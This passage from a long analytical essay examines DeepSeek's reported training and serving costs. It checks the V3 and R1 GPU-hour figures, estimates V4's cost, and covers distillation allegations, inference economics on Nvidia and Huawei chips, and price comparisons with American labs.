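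Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples. But he thought other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that its recipe probably worked well enough without them. DeepSeek could still have used the examples, and outsiders couldn't check directly because it did not publish its training data with the paper.

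In 2026 Anthropic made a broader accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had all distilled its Claude models. Epoch AI gives numbers only for MiniMax, which allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At a guess of 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, over 20 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distill R1. An accusation about Claude wouldn't settle whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models for R1 a year earlier.

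Comparisons of the words and phrases that models overuse also suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's output to training on that of Google's Gemini models. Epoch AI isn't sure how seriously to take this evidence, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's output. A model could also pick up another model's habits from ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek says V3 may have done.

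DeepSeek has admitted to accidental exposure to other models' outputs, and its Qwen experiments show that distillation works. Deliberate copying from OpenAI or Anthropic remains an allegation by competitors. Even if OpenAI's suspicion about R1 is correct, copying would help explain the small cost of R1's additional training but leave the cost of V3 mostly unexplained.

### Fast copying and missed gains

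The four-month gap between o1 and R1 is good evidence for Christiano's diffusion claim. OpenAI kept its recipe secret, yet DeepSeek came close to o1's result with far less computing power. Interconnects argues more generally that new technical recipes rarely give a lab a lasting advantage, because the knowledge usually spreads through a proof of concept or a leak.

The scarcity claim gets much less support. Copying can explain how DeepSeek got something a leader already had, but a missed gain is by definition something the leader lacked. DeepSeek developed latent attention and GRPO, so copying doesn't account for them, though it is unclear whether the closed labs had equivalents. R1 also shows that most rich labs had no public reasoning model until OpenAI showed that the idea worked, so they may have been slow to search for new methods, even though they adopted this one quickly.

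Fast copying could leave more efficiency gains undiscovered. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that firms do too little research when rivals can use the results for free. Epoch AI similarly says that if copying spared followers the cost of experiments, it would also discourage leaders from doing research. MiniMax and Zhipu spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that copying isn't yet that cheap.

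## What DeepSeek's training figures count and leave out

The comparison with Llama and Amodei's trend calculation both assume that DeepSeek reported V3's cost accurately. If DeepSeek hid most of the computing time, V3 was not especially cheap and there is little to explain. If the figure is accurate but covers only part of the work, comparing it with another company's total spending is still misleading.

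### How DeepSeek reached $5.576 million

DeepSeek didn't add up its bills. It counted the GPU-hours in V3's final training run and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 per H800 per hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives this breakdown:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
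| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining makes up about 96% of the total. It took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, cost $10,000.

In the same passage, DeepSeek warns that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with one component removed or changed to measure what that component contributes. The $5.576 million therefore excludes the models with 16 and 229 billion parameters on which DeepSeek tested multi-token prediction. It also excludes salaries, because it covers only chip time.

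A less obvious omission is the training of an R1-series model that wrote text V3 learned from during post-training. The 5,000 GPU-hours reported for post-training can't include that model's training if it took anything like the 101,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1-Zero.

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so the $2 hourly rent per chip stands in for the cost of owning it. If each H800, with its share of the servers and cables, cost $50,000, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $100 million. The run used them for about 57 days, roughly 4% of a four-year working life, which comes to $4 million before electricity. A lab could repeat the run for about $5 million if it could rent the chips, but would need about $100 million up front if it had to buy them.

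The total is proportional to the rent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called $2 "if anything high" in his post *DeepSeek v3*. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a range of $1.50 to $3.00 for Chinese labs, which would put V3's total between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, far below $50 million.

### Whether V3's figure is believable

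Many people doubted the GPU-hours themselves, and Epoch AI checked them against the model's design. Pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 2,048 chips over about 55 days, or roughly 340 trillion operations per second from each chip. The slower variant of the H800 can do about 1,500 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, so DeepSeek got about 23% of the theoretical speed. If DeepSeek had the faster variant, it got closer to 17%.

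The same arithmetic limits how much DeepSeek could have understated its GPU-hours. With every chip always at full speed, the run would have needed about 600,000 GPU-hours, or $1.2 million. If the true total was ten times what DeepSeek reported, its chips ran at about 2% of their theoretical speed, which is hard to believe of a team that reprogrammed its chips to keep them busy. A smaller understatement would be harder to detect. Denain and Wu treat 15–35% of theoretical speed as normal for pretraining, and at 15% the run would have taken about 1.5 times the reported hours.

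The calculation needs two inputs from DeepSeek, V3's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, as Epoch AI did from the configuration file. Outsiders can't check the reported 14.8 trillion tokens, but Epoch AI finds the number reasonable for a model of this size and sees no evidence of underreporting.

William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, came to a similar result from general formulas for the cost of training in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). He calculated 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. His cost estimate was only $2.9 million because he priced a chip at $10,000 a year, or $1.14 an hour, and left out operating costs that he thought could add 50–100%.

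The close match is partly luck, because two of Press's choices affect his total in opposite directions. He assumes that most of V3's training used a context of 32,000 tokens, which raises his total because attention takes more computation on longer texts. DeepSeek extended the model to that length only after pretraining. He also counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, where Epoch AI counts two, and this lowers his total.

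A third check uses Denain and Wu's method for estimating other labs' spending, which converts a run's FLOP into GPU-hours and multiplies them by an hourly price. With V3's FLOP, the H800's 8-bit speed, and their ranges for price and for the share of peak speed a run achieves, the method gives a pretraining cost between $2.6 million and $12 million. DeepSeek's $5.3 million for that stage is well inside the range, so an outsider would have estimated about the right amount without seeing DeepSeek's cost table.

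### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model in January 2025. It published one that September, in the supplementary material to the *Nature* paper. *DeepSeek-R1* has the same breakdown, again at $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 512 H800s for 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | Not broken down | 5,000 | $10,000 |
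| Training R1 | 512 H800s for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Over two-thirds of the $294,000 went on R1-Zero. News reports sometimes merged the training stages. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* gives the training time as 80 hours, but 80 hours on 512 chips costs only $82,000.

The $294,000 excludes the cost of V3, the pretrained model DeepSeek started from, which Scientific American puts at roughly $6 million. DeepSeek's exact figures for the two add up to about $5.9 million. The table also omits the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, with a model of 30 billion parameters. Those experiments were a necessary part of the work, since DeepSeek says the results gave it the confidence to try the method on the full-size model.

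The figures in the R1-Zero row are plausible, though they imply that the chips were far less busy than in pretraining. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million answers. Epoch AI read an average length of about 4,000 tokens from DeepSeek's charts, and estimated eight operations per active parameter per token, because V3's attention needs a lot of computation to generate text. That gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, while 512 H800s could in theory have done about 5.5 × 10²³ in 198 hours. The chips therefore ran at about 1% of their peak speed, or 3% if the answers averaged 10,000 tokens. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing answers one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. Denain and Wu use a range of 1–10% for this stage in their simulation.

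The reported training time is also plausible. In an experiment with a smaller Qwen model, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at once, enough for 16 training steps. If it did the same for R1-Zero, the 10,400 steps make 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. DeepSeek served R1 to users at around 50 tokens per second, which would produce an answer of about 55,000 tokens in 18 minutes. The maximum length was 65,536 tokens, so the time is tight for the longest answers but enough for ordinary ones.

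Before DeepSeek published its figures, Epoch AI estimated that R1's additional training cost about $1 million, which was about three times too high. It assumed, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, that each training step used 65,536 answers, but the real number was 512. Epoch AI had named this number as its largest source of uncertainty. It also wrongly assumed that the chips would be as busy as in pretraining, which partly offset the first error.

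### An estimate for V4

DeepSeek trained two models for the V4 release, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the number of parameters each token uses and the amount of pretraining text, which is enough to estimate training compute at six operations per parameter per token. The table's dollar figures for V4 are estimates based on these numbers, not DeepSeek's own figures. The first cost row assumes that DeepSeek used its chips as efficiently as it did for V3 and paid $2 per chip-hour. The last row uses Denain and Wu's ranges.

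| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters each token uses | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Pretraining FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Cost at V3's efficiency | $5.3 million | $4.0 million | $15.7 million |
| Range | $2.6–12 million | $2.0–9.2 million | $7.6–36 million |

V4-Pro took about three times as much pretraining computation as V3. It probably cost between $10 million and $20 million if H800 prices are a fair guide. They may not be, because DeepSeek tested parts of its V4 software on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and the rental price and speed of one company's chips don't directly apply to the other's.

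The estimate also leaves out post-training, which was negligible for V3 but probably isn't for V4. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, each with its own round of reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them. Reinforcement learning uses chips so inefficiently that even a small amount of arithmetic can take many GPU-hours, so the estimate could be missing a substantial number of them.

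V4-Flash is perhaps more interesting for the question of cheap gains, because it needed about a quarter less pretraining computation than V3. DeepSeek reports that the pretrained version of V4-Flash beats that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most of the company's internal benchmarks. If those tests are fair, DeepSeek found further savings in its already efficient recipe sixteen months after V3.

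### What DeepSeek owns

None of these sums measures DeepSeek's total spending as a company. Outside estimates of V3's cost run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Given the plausibility check, the higher estimates can't describe the final run and make sense only as estimates of the research, staff and hardware behind it.

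The best-known of these larger estimates came from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, at the end of January 2025. It thought DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including around 10,000 H800s and another 10,000 H100s. Most of the rest were H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China after the H800 ban. Others had claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which would be a far more powerful fleet. SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of running them at another $944 million. It claimed more cautiously that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

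SemiAnalysis relied on its own industry research and a model of what servers cost, and did not publish evidence that would let others check the count. DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it, and High-Flyer uses some of them for trading. So even if SemiAnalysis counted correctly, not all of the $1.6 billion went into language models.

The Decoder reports that Nvidia confirmed it had delivered the H800s used for R1 before the export ban took effect, after US officials had suspected DeepSeek of holding H100s without permission. DeepSeek acknowledged in the *Nature* material that it also owned A100s. Neither company confirmed or denied a total of 50,000 chips.

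If the 20,000 H800s and H100s ran all year, they would provide about 175 million GPU-hours. V3's final run used 1.6% of that. DeepSeek might have done a great deal of other work, or many of the chips might have arrived late, served users or run High-Flyer's trading models. SemiAnalysis might also have counted too many chips.

### Final runs as a share of research

Figures from other companies give a rough idea of how much work to expect beyond the final training run. In early January 2026, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu compared those amounts with the estimated cost of the final training runs for each lab's released models. They matched spending to models that came out about a quarter later, because a lab pays for most of a model's development before release.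 They had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

All three companies spent most of the money on experiments at different sizes, on generating training text with other models, and on models they never released.

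The shares are less exact than the decimals suggest. Denain and Wu attribute about 40% of MiniMax's final-run computing to one video model, Hailuo 02. Their middle estimate of its cost is $18 million, in a range from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the research spending still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them. Z.ai's total covers only computing it bought from others, not its own hardware. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a carefully planned final run.

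DeepSeek isn't in the sample. If its final runs took the same 10–23% of research computing, V3's $5.6 million would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million. Similarly, renting the 2,048 chips that trained V3 for a full year would cost about $36 million, and the V3 run used 16% of that. DeepSeek's real total was probably higher, because it released other models in 2024 and developed more new methods than a lab that mainly copies would need to. These are guesses about one year of research, whereas SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion is for machines that would last several years. Spread over four years, the machines cost $400 million a year, which is still seven to sixteen times as much. No public information explains the rest of the gap.

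The missing research costs affect the argument about cheap gains more than the argument about trends. The $5.6 million figure shows that V3's methods were cheap to use, but it excludes what DeepSeek paid to find them. SemiAnalysis wrote that latent attention alone took a team several months. If DeepSeek spent $50 million on research to save perhaps $50 million on a run, a rival could reasonably have decided against doing the same research, unless it expected to reuse the method in many later models. Once DeepSeek published its papers, other labs could learn the same methods at very little cost.

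If followers could skip experiments by learning from leaders, final runs should take up a larger share of their computing. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to tell.

### Like with like

The cost of a final training run should be compared with the cost of another final run, not with a company's overall spending, but much of the coverage of DeepSeek mixed the two. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* sets R1's figure beside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman that "foundational model training" had cost OpenAI "much more" than $100 million. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* opens with Amodei's projection that building a new model could one day cost more than $100 billion, and says that R1's figure seems to have "completely shot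 down" the claim. But Amodei was forecasting how much labs would choose to spend on future models, and reproducing an existing capability cheaply doesn't contradict that.

In April 2026, Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* still credited R1 with the $6 million that DeepSeek had reported for V3. It compared this figure with about $60 million for Meta's Llama and with the billions that OpenAI has invested in its models. The comparison with Llama is fair if the figure is attributed to V3, but the comparison with OpenAI's investment is not.

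Press estimates that the final training runs for models of the GPT-5 and Claude 4 generation cost $20 million to $100 million, though he has to guess the models' sizes because the developers don't publish them. The same formulas give $2.9 million for V3.

| Comparison | DeepSeek's figure | The other figure | Like with like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 and Llama 3.1 405B | $5.6 million, final run | $62 million, final run | Yes. Llama cost 11 times as much. |
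| V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $5.6 million, final run | Probably $20–50 million to train | Roughly. Sonnet cost 4–9 times as much, but Anthropic gave no breakdown. |
| V3 and 2025 frontier models (Press) | $2.9 million by formula | $20–100 million by formula | Yes in method, but the other models are newer and better. |
| R1 and o1 | $294,000, training on top of V3 | OpenAI has published no matching figure | Nobody outside OpenAI can make this comparison. |
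| R1 and Altman's remark (CTV News) | $294,000, training on top of V3 | Over $100 million, whole models | No. V3 and R1 together cost $5.9 million. |
| R1 and Amodei's projection (ITPro) | $294,000, training on top of V3 | $100 billion, a possible future model | No. |
| "R1" and OpenAI's investment (Business Today) | $6 million, V3's final run | Billions, company spending | No. |
| DeepSeek and OpenAI as companies | About $1.6 billion in servers, estimated, over several years | About $5 billion in R&D computing in 2024 | Closer, but one is a stock of machines and the other a year's spending. |
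| DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals | $25–58 million in R&D computing, if its share was like theirs | $141 million at MiniMax, $216 million at Z.ai | In kind, yes, but DeepSeek's side is a guess based on V3 alone. |

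## What it costs DeepSeek to serve its models

A lab pays for a training run once, but every answer its model writes uses more chip time and electricity. Developers call producing these answers serving, or inference. DeepSeek has charged much less for it than the big American labs charge for their best models. It may have found cheaper ways to serve a model, but it may also be accepting a lower profit or selling a smaller model, which would cost any lab less to run. Only cheaper methods would suggest that rivals had missed something.

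### Separate machines, large batches and stored prompts

A chatbot processes all the tokens in a prompt together, so the speed of this step depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch parameters and the key-value cache from memory, so memory speed matters more. If the same chips do both jobs, one user's long prompt delays the next token for other users.

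DeepSeek therefore reads prompts on one set of machines and writes answers on another. An earlier system, DistServe, had already separated the two steps. Hao AI Lab, the research group behind DistServe, says this separation was the default in nearly every major serving system by 2025.

Large batches matter because DeepSeek's models use a mixture of experts. When the model is generating text, each conversation supplies one token per step, and in V3 each expert processes only about one token in 32. A chip handling 100 conversations alone would have to load each expert's 44 million parameters from memory to process about three tokens. DeepSeek instead spreads the experts over many chips and pools the conversations from all of them.

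Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) describes how DeepSeek spreads V3's experts across chips. DeepSeek adds 32 spare copies of busy experts to the 256 in each layer, which makes 288. One group of 32 chips processes prompts, with nine of these experts on each chip, and another group of 144 chips generates answers, with two on each. If each of the 144 chips handles 100 conversations, an average expert gets about 450 tokens per step, compared with about three if it served only one chip's conversations. The chips have to exchange more data, but they waste much less time loading parameters. A company running V3 for a few hundred employees couldn't fill such batches, so DeepSeek's low costs depend partly on having many users.

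DeepSeek also avoids reprocessing text it has already processed. A follow-up question is sent with the whole earlier conversation, and a programming assistant sends the same files repeatedly. DeepSeek stores the key-value cache from the first request and reloads it when a new prompt begins with the same text. Latent attention helps by keeping that cache small. The Decoder reported that stored caches covered 56.3% of input tokens in a 24-hour period in February 2025. By December 2026 the share for one model had reached 97.2%, according to the Hong Kong news report *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* from 香港01.

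### Sparse attention and smaller caches

Those December prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens. At that length, attention would account for most of V3's arithmetic. V3.2 introduced sparse attention, which uses a small calculation to score the earlier tokens, then runs the full calculation only on the highest-scoring ones.

V4 adds compression through two kinds of attention, according to Nvidia. Compressed sparse attention merges the keys and values of several tokens into one entry and then selects among the entries. Heavily compressed attention merges much larger sets of tokens. If a model merged every four tokens, a million-token text would leave 250,000 entries to store and search.

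Nvidia reports that V4 needs 73% fewer operations per token and 90% less cache memory than V3.2. These are DeepSeek's best-case figures, and they apply to a text of a million tokens, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a guide to running the smaller V4 model. The saving must be smaller on a short prompt, where attention is a smaller part of the work. Business Today attributes the 73% cut to V4-Pro and reports a 90% cut in operations for V4-Flash. V4-Pro achieves its saving even though it uses more parameters per token than V3.

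V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, also uses fewer parameters for reading than for writing, with 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. DeepSeek (2026) calls this design a causal encoder–decoder. V4-Flash used 13 billion for both. The change reduces the average number of parameters used per token whenever a request has more than about three new input tokens for every five output tokens. Programming agents should usually exceed that ratio because they read far more than they write.

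The cache shrank too. NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture* gives 890 bytes per token, down from 3,514 in the previous Flash model and about 70,000 in V3. A 98,000-token prompt therefore takes up 87 megabytes in V4.1-Flash, compared with nearly 7 gigabytes in V3. DeepSeek charges as little as 0.02 yuan, about $0.003, per million cached tokens at off-peak times, so the cached part of such a prompt costs the customer about 0.002 yuan.

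### One day's traffic in 2025

DeepSeek gave its first public account of serving costs on 1 March 2025, covering V3 and R1 over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February. The models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. DeepSeek priced all of them at R1's rates, and its theoretical revenue of $562,027 can be rebuilt from the figures in The Decoder and Analytics Vidhya:

| Tokens | Number | R1's price per million | Revenue |
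|---|---|---|---|
| Input, from stored caches | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,923 |
| Input, newly read | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,133 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $561,976 |

The difference of about $50 is due to rounding. The published cost of $87,072 also matches the figures behind it. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* gives an average of 226.75 machines in use, each with eight H800s, for a total of 1,814 chips, fewer than DeepSeek used to train V3. At the assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, 24 hours cost 1,814 × 24 × $2 = $87,072.

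The famous 545% is profit divided by cost:

(562,027 − 87,072) ÷ 87,072 = 5.45

Most companies divide profit by revenue instead, which gives a gross margin of 84.5%. That is high but not unheard of for a software business. Gross margin can never exceed 100%, so the 545% isn't comparable to another company's gross margin.

Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* quotes DeepSeek as saying its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical total. V3 cost users much less than R1, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. It didn't publish how much of its traffic was paid for, but 15.5% of the theoretical revenue would have covered the chip rent. If half the tokens were free and the other half sold at half R1's prices, DeepSeek would have taken in about $140,000, or 1.6 times the rent.

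The way DeepSeek counts cost also favors the company, because it excludes idle machines that were moved to research and training at night. Pandaily reports that serving used 278 machines at its peak. A company with no other use for idle machines would have paid for all 278 around the clock, at $106,752 a day, and its profit would have been 426% of cost. Neither that total nor DeepSeek's own includes salaries or the cost of training the models.

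These sums show that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another, but they can't show that the token counts are right. Two months later, LMSYS, a group that develops open-source serving software, ran an outside test of the serving cost using DeepSeek's model on 96 rented H100s. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a machine with eight chips could read 52,300 tokens or write 22,300 tokens a second. LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model. At that writing speed, the cost implies a rent of about $2 per GPU-hour.

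At the same rent, processing input costs about $0.085 per million tokens. DeepSeek's users sent about 1.6 new input tokens for each output token, so LMSYS's system would have handled that mix for about $0.33 per million output tokens, compared with $0.52 for DeepSeek. A live service should cost more than a test at full load, so DeepSeek doesn't seem to have understated its costs. vLLM, another open-source project, later reported 2,200 tokens a second per H200, a newer Nvidia chip, which is fairly close to LMSYS's 2,800 per H100.

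DeepSeek's API prices in early 2025 were well above the cost of the chips, and anyone with enough traffic could have served the model profitably at the same prices.

### Huawei and Nvidia chips in December 2026

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, a Chinese AI chip, along with about two hours of data from that afternoon's live service. The data compare the Ascend with a rival product that DeepSeek didn't name. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, an article for the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, concludes that the rival is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, both Blackwell chips. DeepSeek's code lists Blackwell among the hardware it supports. A separate DeepSeek library also lists the Ascend's speed on attention as 31–36% of the B200's, close to the ratio in the live data.

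*陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives the revenue in dollars, and *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, gives the speed of reading prompts. The table combines these figures with those in 香港01.

| | Ascend 950DT | Rival, probably Blackwell | Ascend compared with rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per chip-hour | $17.6 (117.9 yuan) | $47.5 (318.1 yuan) | 37% |
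| Reading, tokens per second per chip | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Writing, throughput per chip | | | 42% |
| Writing speed for each user, tokens per second | 138 | 239 | 58% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |

All the live data come from DeepSeek, and no outsider has checked them. Outsiders can run the released code, but it leaves out the systems for storing caches and balancing load between machines, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. Because 97.2% of the input comes from stored caches, the code alone can't reproduce the revenue figures.

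The revenue is again theoretical. DeepSeek multiplied the tokens processed at 80% load by its off-peak prices. Customers paying peak prices would bring in twice as much, but users of a free service bring in nothing. Revenue per chip also falls when load drops below 80%.

The Ascend performs better than its arithmetic speed would suggest because writing depends mostly on memory bandwidth. TecnoAndroid puts its 8-bit speed at 17% of a GB200's but its memory bandwidth at 50%. The 42% in the table probably overstates its relative performance slightly, because the Ascend was also writing more slowly for each user, and operators can usually trade speed per user for total output. At equal speed per user, TecnoAndroid gives about 30%. DeepSeek also used software changes to raise the Ascend's writing throughput from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second per chip, by spreading the experts over 64 chips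 instead of 32 and rewriting much of the low-level code.

The comparison with 2025 is perhaps more useful for judging DeepSeek's margins. In February 2025, its theoretical revenue was $12.91 per H800-hour. Its price for a million cached tokens has since fallen nearly fiftyfold, from $0.14 for R1 to about $0.003 for V4.1-Flash, yet even the Ascend brings in more per hour than the H800 did. Each chip must therefore be handling far more tokens. Some of the increase comes from newer chips and from prompts that repeat more of their text, but cheaper serving clearly explains a lot of the price cut.

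The chips' profitability depends on their cost, but DeepSeek didn't publish its purchase, energy or maintenance costs. *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*, an article in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报, notes that revenue per chip therefore can't show which platform makes more money. Deutsche Bank analyst Tenny Song estimated a gross margin of about 80% on the Ascend, which implies costs of about $3.50 per chip-hour. He warned that Huawei may charge DeepSeek less than it charges others, and treated 80% as an upper estimate for the industry.

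A reported purchase price suggests that Song's cost estimate is cautious. In September, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to buy at least 160,000 of the chips for about $2.56 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), a Chinese analysis. That is $16,000 each, or about 46 cents an hour over four years of constant use. Servers, networking, power and idle time would have to add about $3 an hour to bring the cost to $3.50.

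Deutsche Bank puts the gross margins of Zhipu and MiniMax at only about 30%. If the estimates are right, DeepSeek charges less than they do without accepting a thinner margin, so its advantage must come from better engineering, more traffic or cheaper chips. The estimates don't show how much each contributes.

### Prices against American models

Much of the discussion of DeepSeek's prices compared its models with far more capable ones. Business Today described V4-Pro, at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, as roughly 50 times cheaper than models like Claude Opus. International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* gives about $25 per million output tokens for Claude's top model, which is about seven times V4-Pro's price. Both comparisons are out of date because DeepSeek has been phasing out V4-Pro. Since 14 September 2026,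 it has sent requests for that model to V4.1-Flash and charged the lower V4.1-Flash rates.

V4.1-Flash competes mainly with the American labs' small models. In an October ranking cited by International Business Times, it scored 39.5 on a widely used index of model ability, behind Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 40.9 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 43.4. Dolphin Research, which wrote the 虎嗅网 analysis, judged that Haiku 5.5 was the first American model in this class to offer better value than most Chinese models of similar performance.

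DeepSeek's update of 17 October made it competitive again. Dolphin Research found that the average cost of an agent task fell from 3.3 yuan to 1.3 yuan, or about $0.19, though the list price hadn't changed. The updated model wrote shorter answers, needed fewer retries and used more cached text. Dolphin Research estimated that its strongest setting was slightly better value than Haiku 5.5's. List prices are therefore a poor guide to what customers pay, especially since most American labs don't publish how much of their traffic is served from caches. Dolphin Research thinks two models with similar list prices could produce bills that differ tenfold.

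At this level of ability, there is no large price gap left for rivals' margins to explain. A price gap remains between DeepSeek's models and the American flagships, which some people attribute to the American labs' margins. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish their prices, but not their serving costs per token or the size of their models.

A rough calculation suggests that margins explain some of the price gap. SemiAnalysis measured the cost of serving R1 on different chips, based on what a cloud company pays to own and run them. On a B200, a million tokens cost $0.54 when each user received 71 tokens a second and $1.09 at 100 tokens a second. Dolphin Research estimates that the largest American models have 5 to 10 trillion parameters, about 7 to 15 times as many as R1. If serving cost rises in proportion to size, a model ten times as large as R1 would cost about $5 to $11 per million tokens,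 compared with a price of $25. On these assumptions, the labs charge well above their serving costs, but most of DeepSeek's price advantage over the flagships could come from selling a smaller model.

The estimate could be several times too high or too low. A larger mixture-of-experts model may not use proportionally more parameters per token, and long prompts cost more than the short ones in SemiAnalysis's default test. Early tests of a new model can also greatly overstate its cost because they miss later software improvements. SemiAnalysis found that AMD's engineers made V4 run over 100 times faster on AMD chips within 26 days of the model's release.

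The same measurements show how much American labs gain from better chips. At 71 tokens a second per user, R1 cost $4.86 per million tokens on a Hopper H100, nine times as much as on a Blackwell B200. A lab with plenty of Blackwell chips and ordinary software could therefore have served a model like R1 for less than a lab with excellent software and only Hopper chips. An American lab also has to spend part of what it earns above its serving cost on research.

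## Whether chip shortages caused the gains

People who think richer labs missed cheap gains often say DeepSeek found them because it had few chips and had to use them efficiently. But even if DeepSeek was short of computing power, the shortage may not have caused its inventions.

### What DeepSeek had before V3

High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, bought before the first US export controls of October 2022. In a July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, translated by ChinaTalk, the interviewer described High-Flyer as the only Chinese company outside big tech with such a stock. High-Flyer also had AI staff. Liang said in an earlier interview, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), that many of its original team members worked on AI.

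In the 2024 interview, Liang said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was bans on advanced chips. DeepSeek wasn't looking for investors then, so he had little reason to claim it was short of money, though a Chinese founder risks nothing by blaming American bans.

Amodei claimed nearly the opposite in his January 2025 essay. He wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than US labs, and that the export controls were not the main reason it innovated. He relied on reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had. If so, DeepSeek was a fairly rich lab, but nobody has confirmed that number. Amodei was also defending the export controls, which would look counterproductive if they had made DeepSeek more inventive.

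Liang and Amodei could both be right, because Liang was talking about the chips DeepSeek could buy and Amodei about the chips it already had. A lab can have enough chips for its current model but no legal way to get the ones it needs for the next.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have run out of chips when it trained V3. The final run used 2,048 H800s for under two months. If DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s, as SemiAnalysis thought, it could have used several times as many for that run. It presumably wanted the rest for experiments and serving users.

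### Reading the chip from a model's weights

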